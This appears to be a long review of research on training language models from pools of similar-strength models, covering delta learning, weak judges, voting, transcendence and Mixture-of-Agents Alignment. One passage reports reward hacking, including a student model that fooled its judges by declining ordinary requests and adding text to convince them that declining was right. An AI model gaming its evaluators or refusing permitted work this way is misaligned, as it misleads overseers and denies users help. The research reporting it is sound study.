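Geng and colleagues first tested this on the number of sections with bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 sections on average. After SFT on answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three sections and the other had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three sections, the average barely changed.

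The student had learned "more sections" instead of "three sections". Training on weak pairs can take a student beyond its examples in this way, but it can also make the student overshoot badly when more isn't better.

They then tested general quality with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For 50,000 prompts, they paired the model's own answer with one from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and always marked the larger model's answer as better. Before this training, the larger model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. DPO on these pairs raised its average to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

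This experiment fits the definition of self-improvement because the stronger model in a pool of two improved, and nothing outside the pool wrote or judged the answers. The only judgement needed was that the 8-billion-parameter model is usually better than the 3-billion-parameter one. But the gain was only 0.4 points, and the score on one of the eight benchmarks, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3 points.

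#### Matching Tülu 3's preference data

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 after SFT but before preference training. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's 271,000 preference prompts but replaced the answers. They used no judge and instead had one small model write all the chosen answers and the next smaller model in its family write all the rejected ones.

| Preference data | Average score of the model writing the chosen answers | Student's average after DPO |
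|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o as judge | Many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, math, code, instruction following and other skills. The best small pair did as well as the original data without using GPT-4o, whose judgements alone had cost about $10,000. The recipe also improved another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training that student on its developers' own preference data gave 54.8.

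A better judge wouldn't have helped much. On 80.5% of pairs, GPT-4o's labels matched the simple rule that the larger model's answer is better. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the best dataset with GPT-4o, the student's average was 62.9, slightly lower than with the rule.

In the best pair, however, Qwen 2.5 3B scored slightly higher than the student overall and twice as high on the MATH benchmark (63.1 against 31.2), so it could have acted as a stronger supervisor there. The other two pairs are clearer evidence that a weaker supervisor can help. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 11.4 points weaker than the student and still improved it by 2.1 points. Llama 3.2 3B was slightly weaker than the student on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but its answers helped raise the student's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

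#### Which pairs work

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the delta by having GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the delta grew to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but only until it reached the student's level.

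Two pairings made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the student's own that training pushed the student away from good behaviour.

SFT, by contrast, helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and the gains grew with the teacher's strength. Even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. That comparison is a little unfair to SFT, since the student had already had a round of it with answers from people and GPT-4o.

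#### Why a weak pair can point in the right direction

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in a much simpler setting than a language model. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the task is to label it yes or no. Each model is a vector of length 1 in $d$-dimensional space, and it labels an input yes when the angle between the two is less than 90°. The perfect model is $\theta^*$, the student is $\theta_0$, the better teacher is $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher is $\theta_r$.

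A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to the perfect model. If $a$ is the cosine of that angle, then

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos a$$

Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$. The component of this movement towards the perfect model is proportional to $a_c-a_r$, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are.

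The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors and points in irrelevant directions. It does harm when it reinforces errors that the student already makes. The student improves at first if

$$\kappa=(a_c-a_r)(1-a_0^2)-a_0N>0$$

where $N$ measures the overlap between the student's errors and those in $\theta_c-\theta_r$. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the errors are random in this sense, $N$ is close to zero.

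Suppose a student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. If the errors don't overlap, $\kappa$ is $0.279\times0.345$, or about 0.096, so training helps at first. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

In the same geometry, the improvement can be small. If errors don't overlap, moving the student along $\theta_c-\theta_r$ raises its accuracy to about 80.2% at best. If training continued indefinitely, the teachers' errors would dominate and accuracy would fall to about 57%. So the proof explains why weak pairs can point in the right direction, but not why Tülu gained six points. It also assumes that errors don't overlap, and language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

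#### What delta learning means for a pool

Delta learning is the best evidence so far that preference training doesn't need a stronger supervisor, and some developers have since adopted it. But stronger models had already influenced all the models involved. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and Xu and colleagues note that Meta used answers from Llama 3.1 405B to train Llama 3.2 3B. The experiments therefore can't show whether delta learning would work without this earlier supervision.

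The size of the gain also depended heavily on the student's starting point. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which hadn't yet had preference training, gained up to 6.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fully post-trained, gained 0.6 points from pairs written by weaker models and 0.4 from its own answers paired with its sibling's. The best model in a pool will usually be fully post-trained already, like Llama.

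A pool of equally strong models also has no obvious delta. Adding a weaker model to write the rejected answers creates one and takes little compute. Without a weaker model, the pool needs a judge to determine which of its own answers to each prompt is better.

### Training against a weaker judge

Delta learning uses a fixed set of pairs, but in reinforcement learning the judge scores new answers throughout training, so the student has many chances to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of training with a judge weaker than the one used for the final evaluation.

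The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its scores. These smaller judges then supervised three students of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, the reference judge scored the students on 1,000 new prompts.

Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Most students trained with these judges eventually got top marks from their own judge, but their marks from the reference judge rose for a while and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Larger judges delayed it but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, and neither did a list of grading criteria from the reference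 judge for each prompt.

Other small judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, then reasoned in writing before giving each score. The reference judge also gave their students high scores. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these students, they found that it had learned to fool both judges by declining ordinary requests and adding text meant to convince a judge that declining was the right response.

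The method also worked on a public benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

A judge's agreement with a stronger judge poorly predicted its value in training. Two reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters agreed almost equally well with the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Students trained with the first, which had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, got high marks from the reference judge. Students trained with the second, which had learned only from the reference judge's scores, showed the usual reward hacking.

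These small judges were about the same size as their students, as they would be in a pool, but they had been trained on a stronger judge's scores. An ordinary Qwen3 model without that training, which is closer to what a pool would have, led to very little improvement. A stronger judge doesn't fully solve the problem, since the students fooled gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

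## Theory: when models of similar strength can improve the best of them

The best model in a pool may be able to learn from the others, because the pool may hold information that it lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that a model can't gain information by training on its own output. But a model may already hold information that rarely shows in its answers. In theory, a pool could use both kinds of information by selecting its better answers, cancelling out mistakes that its members make independently, or combining their different specialities.

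### Selecting the better answers

Selection works when judging an answer is easier than writing one. Sudoku is a standard example, since filling in a grid can take a long time but checking a finished one is quick. A model could write many answers to each prompt, keep the ones that it or another model judges good, and train on those.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the possible benefit the generation–verification gap. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers and $g$ the model that judges them. $J(f)$ is the average quality of $f$'s answers, and $J(f_g)$ is the average quality after $g$ has filtered them. Then

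$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 40 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are correct, compared with half of all answers, so the gap is about 17 percentage points. If the judge accepted 80% of wrong answers too, the gap would be zero.

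Training on the accepted answers should raise the model's quality by at least the gap, minus a loss for whatever it fails to copy. The judge only needs to accept good answers more often than bad ones, and doesn't need to be better than the writer at the task.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that had only been pretrained, using 128 answers to each question. On school math problems, medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned in writing before scoring an answer, but the smallest models generally had none. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model. This makes sense because a model that lacks a fact can't use it to check an answer.

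A task that is easy to check in principle, such as Sudoku, can still be too hard for a particular model to check. On 4×4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B was right 8.8% of the time, and selection added 17 points. Selection added nothing for the 7-billion-parameter version.

The benefit also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the training on school math, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds. Two of the models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because they had learned to put their answers in the format the benchmark required.

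In further tests that paired writers with different judges, stronger judges produced larger gaps. Stronger writers produced smaller gaps because their mistakes are harder to spot. This is a problem for the best member of a pool, which is the strongest writer and has no judge stronger than itself.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-training of this kind as sharpening. On their account, the model can already produce good answers, and training makes it produce them more often. They assume that the model can compute a score for each answer, called the self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$. The sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives the answer with the highest score:

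$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$$

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole answer. A model can miss its most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. If it picks the most likely token at each step, it will begin with "Yes". But suppose also that no continuation of "Yes" has a probability above 0.3, while one continuation of "No" has a probability of 0.9. The most probable full answer then begins with "No" and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for any answer that begins with "Yes".

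Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. They sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step. In some of these cases, they fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, which improved it too.

Sharpening with SFT depends on coverage: the model must already give good answers a reasonable probability. If it produces a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 50 will contain one only about 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can overcome this limit in theory. A pool of models might also help, since one member may often produce a good answer that the best member rarely produces.

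Sharpening needs only one model, so it is also the baseline a pool has to beat. Voting doesn't require a pool either. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the majority answer among a model's own samples was more accurate than a typical single answer on three test sets. So if the best member improves after training on a pool's output, the gain may come mostly from repeated sampling rather than from mixing models.

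A mixture does have one advantage, since a different model may judge an answer better than the model that wrote it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of questions with known answers. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, a little more when it checked answers from other models in its family, and most when it checked answers from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more likely one was to accept the other's wrong answers.

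Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models already check their work while solving a problem, since phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's.

These results favour mixed pools, but they don't show that the best member would benefit. A strong judge's average over other families includes its judgements of much weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. The gains were also largest in math and logic and smaller on questions of fact.

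### Cancelling independent mistakes

A pool can also improve on its members without any judge, by voting. Take five models that each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5\approx0.837$$

The majority is right 83.7% of the time, although no single model is right more than 70% of the time. Adding more models of this kind would bring the majority's accuracy ever closer to 100%, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

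Now suppose that on 60% of the questions, all five models share one draw, so they are either all right (with probability 0.7) or all wrong. Voting can't help on those questions. The majority is right with probability

$$0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.837\approx0.755$$

The advantage over a single model falls from 13.7 points to 5.5. Adding models doesn't fully restore it. Even with an unlimited number, the vote would be right on 70% of the shared questions and all of the others, or 82% overall, which is still lower than the accuracy of five independent models.

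A common way to express the loss is the effective number of independent voters. If $n$ models vote and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two models' errors, this number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the example, $n=5$ and $\rho=0.6$, so $n_{\text{eff}}=5/3.4$, or about 1.5. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so any number of these models is equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

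*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the vote. If each model is right with probability $p$, the number of correct votes has variance $np(1-p)\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$. Because of the correlation, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with only $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent voters.

$n_{\text{eff}}$ is only a rough guide to accuracy. The same paper uses it to estimate the majority's accuracy by treating the vote count as normally distributed. For the five models above, the estimate is about 70%, but the true figure is 75.5%. The exact accuracy depends on the pattern of the models' shared errors as well as the amount.

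*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a limit remains in a more gradual case, where a common factor makes each question harder or easier for every model. If each model's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the majority's error rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho$ here measures the strength of the common factor. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\rho=0.6$, the vote is still wrong about 25% of the time however many models take part.

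Voting also works badly when one member is much better than the rest. If one model is right 80% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 75% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent, so using the best model alone would be more accurate.

### Transcendence

A vote improves an answer, but self-improvement requires the benefit to end up in a model's weights. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model that simply imitates a group can outperform every member of it. In their setting, $k$ experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$ each give a probability to every possible answer, and a randomly chosen expert writes each training answer. With unlimited data, the student learns the average of the experts:

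$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y\mid x)$$

Let $R$ be a model's average quality on the test questions. Transcendence means that the student $\hat f$ beats the best expert:

$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

A student that has learned the average of several experts, $\bar f$, also needs a low temperature to outperform the best of them. If it samples its answers from $\bar f$, its quality is the mean of the experts' qualities, which can't exceed the best one. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At zero, the student always picks the most likely option, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts.

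Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature produces transcendence exactly when the student's likeliest answers are better, on average, than the best expert's answers. This happens, for example, if a single expert is right except for random slips, or if each expert is always right in its own area and guesses at random elsewhere.

For example, two such experts might each know the answers to a different half of a set of four-option questions and guess at random on the rest. Each is then right 62.5% of the time. On any question, one expert gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.25, so the average is 0.625 for the correct answer and 0.125 for each wrong one. A student that samples from these averages is right 62.5% of the time, like the experts, but a student that always picks the most likely answer is right every time.

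The example relies on the guesses being random. If each expert instead gave one fixed wrong answer outside its own area, the correct and wrong answers would tie at 0.5, and lowering the temperature wouldn't help.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, on records of human games from the website Lichess, and limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models learned only to predict the next character in a game record, and never saw a board or a list of rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty.

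At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, better than every player they had learned from. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't exceed its limit.

Much of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

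Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. Players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

The experiment is good evidence that a student can surpass its teachers, but a pool of chat models differs in important ways from a crowd of chess players. The crowd was far larger, and many of its mistakes were not shared by other players. Models can also be run at a lower temperature, which people can't do, so a fair test would compare the student with the best member at that member's best temperature. For a single expert with random slips, the whole gain would disappear in that comparison.

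Voting also requires answers that can match. Players in the same position often choose the same move, but two models almost never write the same paragraph. In chat, a model has to compare or merge the answers, which again requires a good judge.

### Combining specialities

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the theory to experts who write about different subjects. They invented thousands of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of them, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right could reach more than 80% accuracy, because the experts who were right about a fact gave the same answer while the others gave many different ones.

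Real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also considered specialists. Take two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the quality of expert $a$'s answer to question $x$, and let $g_a(x)$ be the probability that $a$ wrote the training answer to that question. A student that learns and samples from the mixture can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

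So each expert has to write more often about the questions it answers better. Beating the better expert also requires the quantity on the left to exceed the difference between the two experts' average qualities.

Pooling all the members' answers may waste their specialities. If every member answers every prompt and all the answers go into the training data, $g_a$ and $g_b$ are always equal, so the quantity in the condition is zero. The pool needs a judge or a rule that gives each member more weight on the subjects where it is stronger.

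That judge doesn't have to be very good. Suppose model A is right on 90% of math questions and 60% of law questions, while model B is right on 60% and 85%. With equal numbers of math and law questions, A averages 75% and B averages 72.5%. Always choosing the better model for the subject gives 87.5%. A judge that picks the better model 80% of the time gives 82%, and one that does so more than about 55% of the time beats A alone. But if A were better at both subjects, choosing between them by subject would not help.

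A student might answer questions that none of its teachers could. If one teacher can name a book's author and another can name that author's birthplace, a student that learns from both could work out where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues studied such two-step questions and argue that a student can answer them if reusing the separate facts is simpler for it than memorizing every combination. This would be the most valuable gain for a pool, but large language models learn from much of the same public text, so each may have few facts that the others lack.

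### How alike real models are

The voting and speciality arguments both depend on models being different, but there is now a lot of evidence that they make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if wrong choices were random. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

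Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But even after accounting for this, pairs of more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A pool of the strongest available models may therefore be less diverse than you would expect from the range of developers in it.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Occasionally the answer key is also at fault. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were too rare to explain most of the agreement.

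The correlation $\rho$ in the formula for effective voters also depends on how often models fail on the same questions, so it isn't the same as these percentages. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $\rho$ directly for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

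On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, they were worth about 2.0 votes. This is the closest of Kohli's tests to labelling preference data. Mixing model families didn't solve the problem either. On MNLI, a panel with one judge from each family was worth 1.9 votes, and each of the three most correlated pairs joined judges from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models. The table compares its result with those of Kohli's panel.

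| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The vote never clearly beat the best model. Unequal ability can't be the whole reason, since the nine judges' accuracies on MNLI were all between 64% and 72%. A vote among independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been about 94% accurate on MNLI. But following the best model requires knowing which one it is, and these comparisons used the correct answers to identify it.

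Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Part of this correlation comes from Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if the events were unpredictable. The result is still bad for a pool, because averaging doesn't remove shared errors, whatever their cause. The models are now old, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect more accurate models to be less alike.

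For open-ended writing, the evidence is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between two different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore add little diversity.

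Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a form. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that their answers express the same ideas.

Models' answers do cluster to some extent, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have long used this metaphor too, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

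Similar answers may be correct, but they give a judge less to choose from. A mixture may still offer more variety than one model, since Jiang and colleagues found that a single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Researchers have used a regression on quality and diversity to study whether that variety makes up for including weaker models.

### What shared mistakes leave possible

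Shared mistakes do the most damage to voting, which relies on mistakes cancelling out, but they also make selection harder. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. In the same way, the peers of the best model in a pool could mark it down on the questions where it is better than they are.

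Delta learning may be less vulnerable to shared mistakes. If the chosen and rejected answers contain the same mistake, it isn't part of the difference between them, so training on the pair is unlikely to teach the student that mistake or to correct it.

Specialities are the most promising source of improvement, because they only require that different models are better at different things and that there is a way to tell which model to trust. The models' mistakes don't have to be independent. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the other models probably had useful knowledge that the best one lacked.

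Voting couldn't find it, partly because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models that share an error can easily outvote a lone specialist that has the right answer. It could help to test each model on math, code or law questions with known answers, then give more weight to the best one in each subject. This doesn't require a stronger model, but the known answers are outside information, so it isn't strictly self-improvement.

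The choice of models also matters. Bradley found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model specialized in code, had an unusual pattern of errors compared with the other models, perhaps because of its training data. A pool that includes such specialists may have more to combine than one of general chat models from different companies.

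## Mixture-of-Agents Alignment: the main experiment

Chat models can't easily vote on an answer, so Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) merges their answers into a new one. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used it to make alignment data, a method they called Mixture-of-Agents Alignment (MoAA). Their main experiment was distillation, but they also tested whether the method could improve the best model in a pool.

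### How Mixture-of-Agents works

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced MoA as a way to get better answers without any training. Several models, the proposers, each answer the prompt $x$ separately. Another model, the aggregator $A$, then gets the prompt and all the proposed answers and writes the final answer $y$:

$$y=A(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

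The aggregator is instructed to write one high-quality answer and told that some proposals may be biased or wrong. The same model can be both a proposer and the aggregator. In versions with more layers, several models each write a combined answer, and the next layer combines those answers.

The researchers found that a model tends to write a better answer after seeing other models' answers, even when those answers are worse than the one it would have written alone. With six open-weight models, three layers and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the final aggregator, Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for the best of the six models alone.

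In one example, a user wanted to talk about "Smooth", "a song by Rob Thomas". Llama 3 70B explained that the song was a collaboration between Thomas and the guitarist Carlos Santana. WizardLM-2 8x22B mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, and Qwen1.5-110B described its mix of rock, pop and Latin music. Qwen's combined answer included all of this. The GPT-4 evaluator gave the combined answer a preference score of 0.99, compared with 0.35 for Qwen's own proposal. But WizardLM's proposal also scored 0.99, so the combined answer only matched the best proposal.

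In general, merging the proposals worked better than choosing one of them. The win rate was much lower when Qwen picked one of the six proposals instead of writing a new answer.

Combining answers also seems to be a separate skill from writing them. WizardLM was the best of the six models alone, at 51.3%, but scored only 52.9% as the aggregator in a two-layer setup. Qwen1.5-110B rose from 43.9% alone to 61.3% as the aggregator in the same setup.

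### From a prompt to a training example

MoA is slow and expensive to run because several large models have to answer before the user sees anything. MoAA is meant to train one small model to answer about as well by itself. An example question from one of Wang and colleagues' prompts, "What are the health benefits of drinking green tea?", can show how it works.

1. **Proposing.** WizardLM-2 8x22B, Qwen2 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B each answer the question.
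2. **Combining.** Qwen1.5-110B-Chat reads the four answers and writes a new one.
3. **SFT.** The student learns to reproduce the combined answer. It never sees the four proposals.
4. **Sampling.** After SFT, the student writes five answers of its own to the question, at a temperature of 0.8.
5. **Judging.** A second mixture compares every pair among the five answers, which makes ten pairs.
6. **DPO.** The highest-ranked answer becomes the chosen answer and the lowest-ranked one the rejected answer.

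To judge answers, a model first picks the three most relevant criteria from a list of eight. In the researchers' example, one answer mentions antioxidants, brain function and a possibly lower risk of certain cancers, while another just says that green tea "has stuff that helps your brain". The model picks accuracy, depth and clarity to judge them. For a question about building a bomb, it should pick safety over helpfulness.

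Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B then each write an assessment of the two answers, and Qwen2 72B reads the assessments and names a winner. The mixture judges each pair twice, once in each order, because judges can favour an answer for its position. Judging takes 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 model calls per prompt, not counting the choice of criteria, compared with five calls to write an SFT answer.

Wang and colleagues used about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from UltraChat for SFT, replacing the existing answers with the mixture's. For DPO, they used 6,000 of the UltraFeedback prompts. DPO worked less well on answers written by the mixture than on answers written by the student, perhaps because the mixture's answers were too unlike the student's own.

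### Results with larger teachers

The students in the main experiment were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, both already post-trained by their developers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.33 | 19.5 | 8.01 |
| after SFT | 43.77 | 40.8 | 8.33 |
| after SFT and DPO | 57.23 | 48.3 | 8.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.43 | 42.0 | 8.48 |
| after SFT | 53.79 | 47.6 | 8.65 |
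| after SFT and DPO | 63.75 | 55.6 | 8.91 |
| The mixture that wrote the SFT answers | 62.50 | 75.9 | 9.17 |

On AlpacaEval 2, Gemma scored slightly higher than the mixture used to train it, but it scored 20 points lower on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts.

This is distillation from larger teachers, so it doesn't show that the large models could have improved themselves.

The size of Llama's gain is also uncertain, because its starting scores are 22.33 and 19.5 in the main results but 26.06 and 28.0 in two other tables. The gain is large from either baseline. On Arena-Hard, the total gain is 28.8 points from the lower baseline and 20.3 from the higher one. The lower scores are closer to those that Wang and colleagues give for the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct (24.01 and 20.6).

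As a control, the researchers trained Llama on the original UltraFeedback and UltraChat answers, which came from 2023 models, instead of the new ones. It scored 14.50 on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.7 on Arena-Hard, which was worse than before training, so more SFT on popular prompts doesn't raise the scores by itself.

They also trained Llama on GPT-4o's answers. Llama scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when trained on the mixture's answers, but higher on MT-Bench when trained on GPT-4o's. Several open models together can therefore replace a strong closed teacher, at least on these benchmarks. But the mixture itself also scored higher than GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, so the result doesn't show that a weaker teacher can produce a better student.

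The mixture's answers to the UltraFeedback prompts cost about $366, compared with $429 for GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues put the saving at 23%, but it is 15% by these figures. Together AI, where several of the researchers worked, also reports 15% in its post *Mixture-of-Agents Alignment* (2025). Using the trained student model, Gemma, saves more. The researchers estimate that it achieves 90.6% of the mixture's average benchmark score at 5.4% of the price per token.

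The method also worked on a smaller student, Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the mixture's answers raised its score from 19.9 to 35.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 14.2 to 21.9 on Arena-Hard.

Gains of this size may not require large teachers, though. SFT on the mixture's answers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 42.61 on AlpacaEval 2 and 31.9 on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues report that Meta-Rewarding, in which a Llama 3 model judges its own answers over four rounds of training, scored 39.44 and 29.1.

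### Merging, selecting and pooling

The SFT gain could come from merging the answers or just from having five good teachers. To find out which, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same five models' answers in three simpler ways.

| SFT data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.33 | 19.5 | 8.01 |
| One model's answer per prompt, picked at random | 25.30 | 26.4 | 8.19 |
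| All five models' answers | 27.23 | 26.7 | 8.17 |
| The best of the five answers | 35.62 | 38.6 | 8.36 |
| The mixture's combined answer | 43.77 | 40.8 | 8.33 |

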